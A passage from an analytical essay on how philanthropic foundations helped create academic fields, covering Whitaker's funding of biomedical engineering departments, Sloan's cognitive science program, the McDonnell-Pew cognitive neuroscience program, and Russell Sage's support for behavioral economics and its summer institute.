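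Universities could now apply for Development Awards, Leadership Awards and money for buildings. The University of Virginia won a $3 million Development Award in 1998, along with $7.5 million toward a new building (Newswise, 1998). *BME 2.0* (Miller, Brightman and colleagues, 2023), an article by professors at several of the leading departments, counts 110 awards of $1 million each for hiring faculty. According to the same article, the first Leadership Awards, which went to Johns Hopkins and the University of California, San Diego, in 1998, required the new departments to be in schools of engineering and to develop a full undergraduate curriculum.

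The undergraduate condition probably did a lot to make the departments last, because undergraduates bring tuition every year. In 2002, the department at Washington University in St. Louis was six years old and had 10 full-time faculty members, nearly 70 graduate students and more than 270 undergraduates, according to WashU's *Uncas A. Whitaker Hall dedicated* (2002). Biomedical engineering was already one of the most popular subjects there. A dean would find it much harder to close that department than a research center with ten professors and no undergraduates.

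The foundation helped pay for 13 buildings. In its last ten years, the number of biomedical engineering departments almost tripled, to about 75. By 2003 there were more than 100 programs, including degrees run by professors from several departments.

### Boston University's award

In 2001 the foundation gave Boston University $14 million over five years, and the university added $18 million of its own. The plan, described in B.U. Bridge's *$14M Whitaker Foundation award* (2001), was to hire a dozen professors, fund graduate fellowships, develop courses, and renovate and add laboratories on two campuses. The foundation's reviewers had visited the university and met students as well as faculty. When the foundation explained its choice, it praised the teaching, noting that every professor taught a course each semester regardless of research funding.

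Two years later the department had filled 8 of the 12 posts, renovated two laboratory spaces and introduced a core graduate curriculum (Craig, 2003, *Biomedical engineering thrives on $14M Whitaker grant*). It finished on time in June 2006, with all 12 professors hired. They held secondary appointments in eight other departments, including ophthalmology, pharmacology and physics. The award also paid for part of a new Life Science and Engineering Building. Kenneth Lutchen, the department's chairman, told BU Today that the catch was having to do everything within five years (*A milestone for biomedical engineering*).

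The university's share mattered because the foundation's grant could pay for only the start of the new professors' careers. If a professor costs roughly $150,000 a year in salary and benefits, twelve cost $1.8 million a year. A $14 million grant could cover their first five years, at $9 million, but not their full thirty-year careers, at $54 million. The university had to plan on paying the rest from tuition, federal research grants and its own funds, and the match made it commit at the beginning. By 2006 it had twelve professors with laboratories and students, and dismissing them would have wasted its own $18 million as well as the foundation's $14 million.

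Each Whitaker dollar nominally brought in another $1.29, but the real figure is probably lower. The university might have spent some of the $18 million on biomedical engineering anyway, since it already had a strong department, and some may have come at the expense of other departments. Moving a post from mechanical to biomedical engineering helps the field but does not increase the total number of professors.

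Matching requirements also favor universities that have money. Leadership Awards were for institutions that were already national leaders. Boston University's department was 35 years old when it won, and the award made it larger. A small university with no program and no matching funds could not have competed, so the tripling of departments must have come mainly from the foundation's other awards and from universities that started departments without its help.

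### Which grants mattered most

Katona predicted that the field would miss the grants to new faculty members more than any other Whitaker program. He explained why in slides for a talk, *BME education after Whitaker*. He expected excellent graduate students to find other support. University programs would grow more slowly without institutional awards, but he thought that might be a good thing. Young professors would feel the loss, though he saw cause for optimism in other funders' interest in interdisciplinary research.

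Two grantees whom Bloom interviewed supported his view. Peter Ma, who worked on scaffolds for growing cartilage, said he had not been ready to compete for NIH money when he received his Whitaker grant. Darrell Irvine received one of the last grants, in 2003, for work on immune cells in synthetic collagen. He thought it extremely unlikely that the NIH would have funded him with so few results, but he expected his Whitaker results to persuade it. New professors need a grant to get the results that would win them federal money, so a modest early grant can make a large difference. However, both men had succeeded, and Bloom had no interviews with anyone the foundation had turned down.

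The Roundtable reports that the 1,500 engineers whose careers the foundation launched invented more than 200 significant products, started more than 100 companies and received 278 patents, about one for every five engineers. Like Beadle's count of Nobel laureates, these figures have no comparison group.

Katona was also predicting what would happen when the money stopped, and a program can be missed because its effects don't last. New professors arrive every year and each needs a first grant, so the foundation's closing hurt the next group immediately. A department that the foundation helped to start in 1996 still had its professors and students in 2007. Katona's answer is some help to a funder deciding where the next dollar would be most useful in a mature field, but it is much weaker evidence of which program did the most to build the field in the 1990s.

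The foundation's two periods allow a crude comparison. From 1976 to 1990 it gave mostly research grants, and the number of degree programs rose from about 40 to about 50. Over the next thirteen years it also paid for fellowships, hiring, curricula and buildings, and the number rose to more than 100. This is some evidence for institution building, since universities do not usually start a degree program because one of their professors has won a research grant. But the annual budget also more than quadrupled in the second period, to $65 million, and it is unclear how many programs would have started if all of that money had gone to research grants.

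The fellowships have the weakest claim to having created the field. There were fewer than a third as many fellows as new-faculty grantees, and most of the 92 or more applicants rejected in the first competition probably got through graduate school some other way. Training may still have been important, because the departments trained thousands of students, far more than the fellowships did. Students or their families paid for much of that training through tuition.

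One of the foundation's best grants may have been a much smaller one, $15,000 for the Biomedical Engineering Society's first meeting of its own, in 1990. In the late 1980s the society met as a guest of the physiologists, and another conference where its members presented work had just collapsed. H.K. Chang, the society's president in 1989 and 1990, asked the foundation's president for help while they were jogging in Washington. Former presidents remember attendance at the first meeting differently, from 83 to about 250, but by 1993 it was about 570 and the meeting made a profit. More than 1,300 people registered in 1998. The society's board had already voted nine to one to organize a meeting, so the grant did not create the idea, and Chang's successors might have found the money elsewhere. But the society had little money of its own, and in 1992 its reserves were less than one year of its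 executive director's salary.

### Biology, students and federal money

Katona thought that the foundation sped up the field's growth but was not the main cause. In his slides, he answered the question of whether the field depended on Whitaker with "NO!!" In the society's history, he lists advances in biology as the first cause. Biologists were learning how genes and molecules control cells, which gave engineers new things to measure, model and build. He lists students' growing interest second, and mentions that medical companies had begun to hire biomedical engineers.

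He had a reason to say so, since he was reassuring a field that was about to lose its main funder. Others had reasons to say the opposite, including Shu Chien, whom the Roundtable quotes as calling the foundation's effect unprecedented. Chien led the San Diego department when it won one of the first Leadership Awards.

Better biology cannot be the whole explanation, because biology departments, medical schools and chemical engineering departments could all have hired the people doing the new work. Miller and colleagues recall that before the 1990s, students who wanted to study the pacing of the heart typically concentrated in electrical engineering, and those who wanted to work on biomaterials chose materials science or chemical engineering. Progress in biology and computing might have just made those options more attractive. The Whitaker awards gave universities a reason to set up separate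 departments instead.

Students were interested before the large awards began. The society had 906 student members in 1991–92, up from 462 in 1988 by its president's count, although it had also made joining easier. The field still attracts a larger share of women than engineering as a whole. Women earned 53.6 percent of its bachelor's degrees, against 25 percent across engineering, in the latest annual count by the American Society for Engineering Education (*Engineering & Engineering Technology by the Numbers, 2024*, 2025). But students cannot major in a subject that their university does not offer. Demand and Whitaker's money probably worked together, with the foundation paying to start departments and students then making them worth keeping.

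Federal money explains the field's survival better than its growth in the 1990s. In December 2000 President Clinton signed the law that created the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, a branch of the NIH with a budget for this kind of research. The institute ended the dispute over which agency should fund engineers who worked on medicine, but by then the field's expansion was well under way. Miller and colleagues think it likely that the growth Whitaker had paid for led to the institute. The society's history also credits the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering, an umbrella body that began in the early 1990s and argued for the field in Washington.

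The Wallace H. Coulter Foundation started in 1998, and together it and the Whitaker Foundation invested over $1 billion in biomedical engineering, according to DiMeo, Afamefuna and colleagues (2021) in *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development*. Coulter's translational grants, which aim to turn research into treatments, required a faculty member to work with a practicing clinician. They did not replace Whitaker's grants to new professors, who often had only an idea and an empty laboratory.

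### After 2006

The field did not shrink when the foundation closed. Miller and colleagues count well over a hundred programs today. American universities awarded 8,181 bachelor's degrees in biomedical engineering in the 2024 count, about 6 percent of all engineering bachelor's degrees and more than the 7,766 in chemical engineering. Growth may be over, since Data USA's *Biomedical Engineering* counts 13,914 degrees at all levels in 2024, slightly fewer than the year before.

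Jobs have not grown to match. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bioengineers and Biomedical Engineers* reports 23,800 jobs in 2025 and projects about 1,200 openings a year until 2035, or roughly one for every seven new bachelor's graduates. The table compares degrees with the bureau's job figures for 2024.

| Field | Bachelor's degrees | Jobs in the occupation | Jobs per new graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
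| Biomedical | 8,181 | 22,200 | 2.7 |
| Chemical | 7,766 | 21,600 | 2.8 |
| Aerospace | 5,618 | 71,600 | 12.7 |
| Civil | 10,703 | 368,900 | 34.5 |

The ratio is almost the same as in chemical engineering, an older field with a median salary of $125,040, though it looks alarming compared with the ratio in civil engineering. The median for biomedical engineers is $109,370, about the same as for engineers in general. Counts by job title also miss many graduates, because someone with a biomedical degree who designs software for a device company may be counted as a software developer.

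Many graduates never intended to be biomedical engineers. The University of Pittsburgh's *Undergraduate Program Fact Sheet* reports that 48 percent of those who graduated between 2021 and 2025 went into industry, 24 percent to graduate school and 14 percent into medicine and other health professions. Duke Biomedical Engineering's *Undergraduate Student Outcomes* reports that 65 percent of recent classes were working six months after graduating and 29 percent were continuing their education. Both programs are well established, and graduates of weaker ones may do worse.

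Employers have a more specific complaint, which may come partly from the way the field grew. DiMeo and colleagues describe a persistent gap between what students learn and what companies need, and attribute it partly to professors, most of whom are researchers with little experience of industry. Katona had already noted in his slides that departments were becoming more research-oriented although most of their graduates would work in industry. The foundation had set up internships at 33 universities to help, but it had also chosen close to 1,500 young professors for their research, and many of them went on to teach the students.

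## Cognitive science and the Sloan Foundation

Cognitive science is the study of mind and intelligence by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, philosophers, neuroscientists and anthropologists. In 1976 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation set up a program to get these researchers talking to one another. Sloan mostly paid for contact between professors in existing departments, while the Whitaker Foundation paid for new professorships and departments in biomedical engineering. Cognitive science now has a society, a journal and dozens of degree programs, but its researchers still disagree about whether it is a field.

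### Before Sloan's money

In the 1940s most American experimental psychologists were behaviorists, who held that psychology could be a science only if it studied behavior and not the mind. George Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, recalls learning to translate his ideas into behaviorist jargon as a graduate student at Harvard. He dates the conception of cognitive science to September 11, 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That day Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic, the linguist Noam Chomsky presented his theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thinking belonged together, though nobody yet thought the combination needed a name.

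A deliberate attempt to train people followed two years later. The Social Science Research Council, an American body that promotes social science research, had appointed a committee on simulating human thinking with computers. With money from the Ford Foundation, the committee held a three-week institute in summer 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica that had its own computer. Newell and Simon directed the institute and chose 17 psychologists and 3 sociologists from a much larger number of able applicants (*Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, 1958).

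About three quarters of the participants came a week early to learn basic programming. The whole group then studied existing programs that played chess or proved theorems, and learned the language Newell and Simon's team had used to write them. In the second week they split into about half a dozen teams to write their own programs. The staff privately thought this unrealistic, since graduate students usually needed a semester to learn as much. One team simulated how a person guesses in a two-choice experiment, and another, which included Miller, got the computer to produce a grammatical English sentence. Several others went home with programs that almost worked.

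In the Social Science Research Council's *Simulating Cognition*, the historian Hunter Heyck compared what the participants and staff published before and after the institute. Nearly half noticeably changed their topics or methods. Robert Abelson, for example, moved from the statistics of measurement to computer simulations of belief systems and presidential elections. The others mostly continued as before, but knew more about computers.

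Changing the direction of nearly half a group in three or four weeks is impressive for a training program. But as Heyck points out, these people had applied because the subject already interested them, and some would have taken it up anyway. Comparing the attendees with the able applicants the committee turned away would show much more about the program's effect, but Heyck follows only those who attended.

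He also gives the institute part of the credit for the spread of mathematical modeling in the social sciences, which is harder to believe. In 1960, about 25 percent of articles in the leading journals he sampled used modeling, up from almost none before 1950. But the share was only 18 percent in *Psychological Review*, compared with 48 percent in the main political science journal, although 17 of the institute's 20 participants were psychologists and none were political scientists.

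In 1960 Miller and fellow psychologist Jerome Bruner founded the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. In *Las primeras décadas de la ciencia cognitiva*, a chapter of his history of the field, Howard Gardner (1987) describes the center as a meeting place for advanced students and professors on sabbatical, who often stayed a semester or a year. Almost everyone of note in the field visited at some point. Gardner thinks the center's own research was probably replaceable, but that its ideas influenced nearly every young scholar in the area.

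Even at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, the mixing of disciplines did not last. In *Instituting the science of mind*, the historian Jamie Cohen-Cole (2007) finds that the center's researchers at first exchanged ideas and methods across disciplines, but after several years, with their work well under way, they worked in parallel. The center closed in 1972.

Its most visible product was a generation of psychologists. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, describe its influence on the new subject of cognitive psychology, which had a landmark book by 1967 and its own journal by 1970. The book's author, Ulric Neisser, had been a frequent visitor. By the time Sloan became interested, Carnegie's money had already helped change one of the disciplines Sloan hoped to connect.

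### How Sloan chose the field

Sloan ran what it called "particular programs," which put a substantial sum into one area for a limited time in the hope of a significant advance. It had just finished one in neuroscience, which Miller calls highly successful, and two of its vice presidents thought the next step was to connect the brain with the mind. According to Gardner, the foundation was considering several fields at the beginning of 1975, had begun to look seriously at cognitive science by the end of the year, and consulted leading scientists in 1976.

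The program could easily have been limited to artificial intelligence. Miller heard of the program in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a Sloan staff member. As Miller recalled, Klivington had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was thinking of recommending artificial intelligence. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the foundation would end up buying computers if it did, and that the field was only part of a larger movement involving at least six disciplines. People were already accusing Sloan of becoming part of MIT's endowment, so the foundation was glad to hear a case for spreading the money more widely.

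Sloan then assembled a committee from the various disciplines to summarize the state of cognitive science and recommend what to do. It met once, in Kansas City. Each member knew his own field and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, the experts in one discipline would not judge work in another. Instead, each wrote a summary of his own field, and Miller and two other editors "patched together" a report in 1978.

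In the report's one figure, the committee placed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon and drew a line between two of them wherever researchers were already combining their methods, as psycholinguists did with linguistics and psychology. It drew lines for 11 of the 15 possible pairs. By this count, most of the connections that Sloan wanted to encourage already existed, but the meeting in Kansas City suggests that few people could follow more than one or two of them.

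### What the money paid for

After a second group of experts reviewed the report, Sloan gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Gardner says Sloan committed $15 million over five to seven years and later raised this to $20 million. Miller does not say how much went to university centers, workshops, postdoctoral places and research, so the kind of comparison that Warren Weaver's accounts allow for the Rockefeller Foundation is not possible here.

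The largest grants went to universities to establish research centers, according to *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, Neil Stillings's report on a 1993 National Science Foundation workshop. The centers were meant to bring people from different departments to the same seminars, colloquia and symposia. Members kept their jobs in psychology, linguistics or computer science, where they taught most of their courses.

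Sloan also paid for meetings. The University of California, San Diego, used part of its grant for a 1979 conference in La Jolla, which the organizers announced as the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. Sloan helped pay for the third annual meeting, in Berkeley (Cognitive Science Society, 1981), and funded three conferences on teaching the subject, at the University of Rochester, Vassar College and Hampshire College. One of the smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga, a neuroscientist at Cornell's medical school, and Miller credits that grant with starting what became cognitive neuroscience.

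Events at San Diego show what contact between disciplines could achieve. In June 1979 two visiting scholars there, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist James Anderson, organized a small conference for neuroscientists, psychologists, mathematicians and engineers. Abrahamsen and Bechtel call it the turning point in the revival of artificial neural networks, which are networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. Members of the group that formed at San Diego later changed the field by publishing a method for training networks with several layers. Abrahamsen and Bechtel do not say whether Sloan's grant paid for the conference, but it was the kind of event the centers were meant to make possible.

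Sloan's part in founding the field was smaller than these dates might suggest. The University of Chicago and Hampshire College had organized programs by about 1970, the term "cognitive science" appeared in two books in 1975, and researchers launched the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977, all before the 1978 report. The society might also have started without Sloan, since it needed little more than a conference and some dues. Stillings writes that the program "facilitated" the field's growth, which seems about right.

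Sloan did not renew the program, which Miller regretted. He wrote in 2003 that many scholars had become familiar with other disciplines and more tolerant of them, but that some veterans of those years doubted whether the program had succeeded. He preferred to speak of the cognitive sciences, in the plural.

### Why few centers became departments

By 1993 more than 40 American universities and colleges had undergraduate programs in cognitive science. Vassar's, which began in 1982, was the first in the world to offer a bachelor's degree in the subject, according to Vassar College's chronology entry *April 25, 1980*. But Stillings could name only a few cognitive science departments, at Brown, MIT and San Diego. Nearly everywhere else, the program was shared between departments, and the weakest programs were just lists in the course catalog, overseen by a few designated professors.

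Stillings explains this mostly by the interests of the older departments. A new department of cognitive science would compete with them for students, space, operating money and appointments, and professors needed their existing department's agreement to take on new duties or leave. Professors who wanted to start a program sometimes feared that doing so would hurt their chances of tenure. Without a department, they often had to renegotiate budgets and teaching, and found it hard to get new posts.

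Low enrollment further weakened the case for a department. A typical program attracted 1 or 2 percent of each class, and colleges with fewer than 2,000 students might have four or five majors a year and sometimes none. Cognitive science competed for students with psychology, biology, philosophy and computer science, which had laboratories and familiar names. Students thought it was abstract, and it led to relatively few jobs outside universities. Biomedical engineering, by contrast, had plenty of undergraduates.

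MIT formed its department differently. John Rubin's *An MIT Brainchild Is Exploring New Territories Of The Mind* describes the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences as a merger and expansion of the university's psychology department and its neuroscience college. MIT put the new name on posts it already had instead of persuading other departments to give up posts.

Sloan's grants might have produced more departments if the foundation had required universities to match them with permanent posts, as Whitaker later did at Boston University. But Whitaker had far more money and could count on engineering schools as hosts. Cognitive science had no obvious host, since the six disciplines belonged to different parts of the university.

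The lack of departments limited training. In 1991 another workshop for the National Science Foundation gave its highest priority for new money to programs that would enlarge "the working corps of interdisciplinary cognitive scientists." So about a decade after Sloan's grants began, the field's leaders still thought they had too few people trained across disciplines. Most undergraduate programs relied on courses that older departments had designed for their own students. A student interested in language might take syntax in linguistics, psycholinguistics in psychology and language processing in computer science, then have to work out alone how they fitted together. Some graduate faculty complained that students from these programs knew a little about everything and lacked depth.

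### The dispute over whether it is a field

In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Rafael Núñez, of San Diego's own cognitive science department, and five colleagues argued that the plan had failed and that a program of many disciplines had never become one coherent interdisciplinary field. They used four indicators, two based on publications and citations and two on how universities organize and teach the subject. They found that psychology had largely absorbed the field's publications, and that universities showed strikingly little agreement about what students should learn.

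The teaching result fits Stillings's view in 1993 that the major needed more standard content, which he thought the Cognitive Science Society should eventually recommend. But he also found a strong family resemblance between programs, and nearly all of those he examined imposed a good deal of structure on their students.

In the journal's first volume, published in 1977, Abrahamsen and Bechtel counted eight articles by computer scientists, six by psychologists and one by authors from both disciplines. None came from linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience or anthropology departments. If most of the work now comes from psychology, cognitive science has lost its early balance between computer science and psychology, but it never had an even mix of all six disciplines.

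Other cognitive scientists responded in commentaries in *Topics in Cognitive Science*. In *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, the computer scientists Paul Rosenbloom and Kenneth Forbus (2019) agree that the field has converged in many ways with cognitive psychology, but think it has kept a distinctive interdisciplinary character. The shortage of departments doesn't surprise them, since most interdisciplinary programs never become departments. This is a fair answer to whether cognitive science did worse than other interdisciplinary fields, but new PhDs in cognitive science must still persuade a psychology or computer science department to hire them.

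The argument continued in a 2023 issue of *Rivista internazionale di filosofia e psicologia*. Max Coltheart evidently does not regard psychology's dominance as a failure, since he titled his article *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, while Lisa Osbeck and Saulo de Freitas Araujo write about a pluralistic future.

The two sides disagree more about what Sloan and its advisers should have aimed for than about the facts. Miller's "original dream" was a unified science of how the mind works and how the brain carries it out, and nobody in the dispute claims that such a science exists. Cognitive science does fairly well by the looser test of a lasting community with its own training, meetings and money. The society and the journal have lasted for more than four decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* counted more than sixty universities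 with programs in North America and Europe by 2007. The field's weak point is the supply of jobs specifically in cognitive science. Even psycholinguists, who contributed a great deal to the field, mostly thought of themselves as something else, according to Abrahamsen and Bechtel.

### The McDonnell-Pew program

Cognitive neuroscience studies how the brain produces mental processes such as memory and attention. According to John Bruer in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering George A. Miller*, Miller and Gazzaniga coined the name over martinis at Rockefeller University in the 1970s. Bruer, who had learned about psychology from Miller as a graduate student in philosophy, became president of the James S. McDonnell Foundation in 1986 and asked Miller to help organize a program in the new area.

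The McDonnell Foundation planned much more thoroughly than Sloan had. Miller chaired a first meeting, whose members advised the foundation to fund a summer institute and five study panels. On each panel, psychologists and neuroscientists worked together on one topic (memory, emotion, attention, action or higher cognitive skills). Sloan's committee had divided its report by discipline, so its members never had to agree on a research problem. After eighteen months the McDonnell Foundation had guidelines for the program and a partner, the Pew Charitable Trusts.

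The two foundations provided $12 million for the first three years. Pennisi reports in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that more than a dozen universities competed and that six institutions were to receive $1.2 million each for centers. The centers would take $7.2 million, or 60 percent of the total.

The remaining $4.8 million could pay for individuals. According to Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience*, a main aim was to support exceptional postdoctoral work that other funders were unlikely to pay for. A researcher could get $30,000 a year for two years, so the money would have paid for at most 80 of these two-year grants. The program preferred projects that combined at least two parts of cognitive neuroscience. Scientists could also apply for one year of postdoctoral training in a field other than their own. These grants paid one person to learn two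 disciplines, whereas Sloan had previously paid people from different disciplines to meet.

Cognitive neuroscience soon had the usual signs of a field. William Hirst, a former postdoctoral fellow with Miller, credits Miller and Gazzaniga with establishing the summer institute, the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* and the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The federal government also began to pay for training. The abstract of one NIH grant, *Training Program in Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes a program in San Diego with 26 faculty members, seven of whom had joined since the previous renewal. The James S. McDonnell Foundation had given the university there one of its $1.2 million center grants, under the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski.

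Cognitive neuroscience had advantages besides the retraining grants and careful planning. Its task was easier, since it mainly had to connect one pair of disciplines, compared with fifteen pairs for Sloan. It also had new machines such as positron emission tomography, which shows where the brain is active by tracking a radioactive tracer. This gave psychologists a reason to work with neuroscientists even without foundation money, and Stillings was already describing the combination as very productive in 1993. Brain research could also draw on federal health money, which research on grammar or logic could not easily do. Sloan deserves some of the credit too, since it supported Gazzaniga's early work in the area.

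The centers did not always become permanent parts of their universities. When Gazzaniga moved from Dartmouth College to the University of California, Davis, he started a new center there, and the McDonnell Foundation's record shows a one-year renewal of $480,000 in 1993 to support it. Like cognitive science, cognitive neuroscience mostly depends on other departments. Graduate students in the San Diego training program belong to psychology, biology, neuroscience or the university's cognitive science department, but an NIH grant pays to train them together.

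## Behavioral economics and the Sloan and Russell Sage foundations

Behavioral economics uses findings from psychology to explain how people make economic decisions, such as how much to save or what price to accept. It focuses on the predictable ways people depart from the rational choices that standard economic models assume.

Sloan's work in behavioral economics began when Eric Wanner, a psychologist who joined the foundation in 1982, proposed applying cognitive science to economics. He continued the work as president of the Russell Sage Foundation, a smaller funder of social science. The two foundations spent a tiny fraction of what the Whitaker Foundation spent on biomedical engineering. They first supported a small group of researchers and turned to training about ten years later.

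### Simon, Katona and the older versions

George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, used the term "behavioral economics" as early as 1947. He surveyed consumers and business owners about their savings, attitudes and expectations. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people lack the information and mental capacity to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. He called this limit "bounded rationality" and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978.

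Svorenčík and Truc write in *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* that neither Herbert Simon nor George Katona left a lasting community of behavioral economists. Economists cited Simon often, but mostly for a 1955 paper, the one closest to the mathematical style they were used to. Simon moved on to cognitive science and artificial intelligence. The economist James Tobin wrote that Katona put economists off with his disdain for models in which people maximize their own benefit. In the 1950s and 1960s, the University of Michigan alone had four research programs connecting economics and psychology, and they largely ignored one another.

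The older approaches acquired several outward signs of a field. The *Journal of Behavioral Economics* started in 1972, and two related journals followed in 1980 and 1981. Simon and the young economist Richard Thaler were among the many founders of the Society for the Advancement of Behavioral Economics in 1982, and Sloan paid for the first annual conference the society sponsored. Yet the society lapsed for four years from 1988, and in 1991 the journal became the *Journal of Socio-Economics*. The journal's contributors had welcomed Keynesians, Austrians, institutionalists and followers of both Katona and Simon, who had little in common except dissatisfaction with mainstream economics. This suggests that a journal does little for researchers who do not share a problem.

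Bhide's *Richard Thaler & Co* gives another explanation, that nobody invested in training and networks for the older version of behavioral economics as Wanner later did for the new one. This is mostly right, but Simon had helped run one well-funded training program, the 1958 institute at RAND. Its participants were psychologists and sociologists, so none of them returned to an economics department.

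### Wanner's program

The new version began with two Israeli psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed in the 1970s that people judge probabilities with mental shortcuts that lead to predictable errors. In 1979 they published "prospect theory," a mathematical description of how people weigh risky gains and losses. Thaler had meanwhile been collecting examples of behavior that economic theory could not explain, and their work suggested to him that the errors followed a pattern.

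Thaler met Kahneman and Tversky without any help from Sloan. The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) had given Kahneman a fellowship at Stanford for 1977–78, and Tversky was visiting the university's psychology department. Thaler persuaded the health economist Victor Fuchs to find him a post for the year at an office on the same hill as CASBS. He and Kahneman went for long walks, and by the end of the year Thaler had decided to devote his career to the subject. The central collaboration was about five years old when Wanner arrived at Sloan.

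Wanner met Kahneman and Tversky at a cognitive science conference in 1982 and asked them over a beer how a foundation could help. In an interview that the Russell Sage Foundation quotes, Kahneman recalled answering that it was not a project on which one could "spend a lot of money honestly." He also advised Wanner to fund economists who were open to psychology, rather than fund psychologists in the hope that they would change economics. Sloan therefore used its first grant, in 1983, to pay for Thaler's sabbatical year with Kahneman in Vancouver. In cognitive science, by contrast, Sloan had spread its money over several universities and tried to connect six disciplines at once.

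The program formally began in 1984 and aimed both to advance Simon's approach and to study the anomalies that interested Kahneman and Tversky. By 1985 the study of anomalies dominated. Wanner became president of Russell Sage in 1986, and the two foundations ran the program together. Wanner soon gave the program nearly half of Russell Sage's research budget, according to *Behavioral Science and its Social Problems* (Valasek 2022), a dissertation that draws on the foundation's archives.

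Much of the money paid for people to meet. In late 1987 the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed a working group to Wanner, who left most of the recruiting to him. They discussed how much to pay each member per meeting. Herrnstein wrote in a memo that the group should get economists, and the rest of the world, to pay attention to behavioral economics. By September 1988 the group had settled on intertemporal choice, or how people weigh rewards now against rewards later. After about four years of meetings, most of its members contributed to a book, *Choice Over Time* (1992).

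The group's subject shows how a finding from psychology could become an economic model. Herrnstein had found that pigeons divide their choices between two options in proportion to the rewards each one yields. The psychiatrist George Ainslie realized that this implied a particular way of discounting the future, in which a reward A that arrives after D days has a present value of roughly

V = A / (1 + kD),

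where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.1. A choice between $50 today and $100 in 20 days compares $50 with $100/3, or about $33, so the person takes the $50. If both rewards are 30 days further away, the values are $12.50 and about $16.70, and the person prefers to wait for the $100. People therefore plan to be patient and then give in when the smaller reward is close. In the standard economic model, adding the same delay to both options never changes the choice.

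Kahneman, Thaler and Wanner chose finance as a target in 1985 because economists considered financial markets the most efficient of all, and so the least likely to show irrational behavior. The first major test, a conference at the University of Chicago in June 1986, went badly. Wanner recalled that finance economists were "out to kill them" and that some of the papers were simply attempts to ridicule behavioral finance. The dispute prompted Thaler to start a column called "Anomalies" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which ran for fourteen installments between 1987 and 1991. Russell Sage then paid for workshops on behavioral finance, which Thaler and the economist Robert Shiller began in July 1991. Bhide, who attended throughout the 1990s, remembers them growing from small meeting rooms to packed halls.

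Russell Sage put $8.3 million into behavioral economics between 1986 and about 2011, or roughly $330,000 a year, not counting Sloan's spending. Sloan had committed up to $20 million to cognitive science over a much shorter period. Behavioral economics cost less to support because most of the researchers already had university posts, so the foundations were mainly paying for their time together and some of their research.

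Sloan withdrew in 1989. In 1992 Russell Sage's trustees closed the main program and replaced it with a smaller one on a much lower annual budget.

### Training after 1992

The trustees wanted the field to address social problems and public policy, but instead of choosing the problems themselves, they set up a group of researchers, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, to develop the subject as it saw fit. By 2013, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Behavioral Economics Roundtable Member Colin Camerer Named 2013 MacArthur Fellow*, the Roundtable had 28 members, and its main activities were a program of small grants, a summer workshop and a book series. Although the trustees created the Roundtable to apply research to policy, it spent much of its effort on recruiting and training researchers.

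The small grants went to advanced doctoral students and to untenured professors no more than two years out of graduate school. The normal maximum is $7,500, according to Seton Hall University, which advertised the grants to its researchers. That is enough to pay participants in a modest experiment. Each grant funded a project, but its stated purposes included persuading young researchers to enter the field. The Russell Sage Foundation's *New Small Grants in Behavioral Economics* reports that one recipient at New York University tested anomalies in how people discount the future.

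Kahneman suggested the summer institute, which has run roughly every two years since 1994. At first it gave about 30 advanced graduate students and junior professors two weeks of teaching. The Russell Sage Foundation awarded $127,025 for the second institute, according to its *1996 Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics*, and $199,998 for the sixteenth, according to its *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute*. These grants came to about $4,200 and $6,700 per participant. Prices roughly doubled between the two, so the later institute cost less in real terms, though it had only eight days of formal teaching.

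If every institute cost between these two amounts, all sixteen together cost between $2 million and $3.2 million. At about 30 students each, they trained roughly 480 people. The whole series may have cost less than the $14 million Boston University received for a building and professorships under the Whitaker award. Most students returned to doctoral programs that universities were already paying for.

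### Do the field's leaders owe anything to the institute?

According to the foundation, most leaders in behavioral economics have been students at the institute. Colin Camerer of the California Institute of Technology calls it, dollar for dollar, "the best social-science investment any foundation has ever made." He is a founding member of the Roundtable, whose members taught there.

The foundation's statement cannot apply to the founders. Kahneman credited the integration of psychology into economics mostly to Thaler and a group of younger economists, including Camerer, George Loewenstein, Matthew Rabin, David Laibson, Terrance Odean and Sendhil Mullainathan. The foundation lists Laibson, Odean and Mullainathan among the institute's graduates. Camerer and Loewenstein had joined the program early in their careers, before the institute existed. Rabin now runs the institute with Laibson. The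 statement is more plausible for people who entered the field after 1994, though the foundation does not define "leader" or publish a list of leaders.

The selection process also makes the result less surprising. Applicants for 2026 had to send transcripts, a statement of their interest in behavioral economics and two letters of recommendation. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics* asks referees for each student's approximate rank in the doctoral class, research potential and any involvement in the field. The foundation expects many highly qualified applicants. An organizer who picks the 30 strongest and most interested will pick many future leaders even if the teaching has no effect, which makes any selective training program hard to evaluate.

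Laibson might well have worked on the subject anyway. He credits the psychologist Herrnstein, who died in 1994, with inspiring the model of impatience for which he is best known. If so, the direction of his work owes at least as much to Herrnstein and to research that the program supported as to two weeks of summer teaching.

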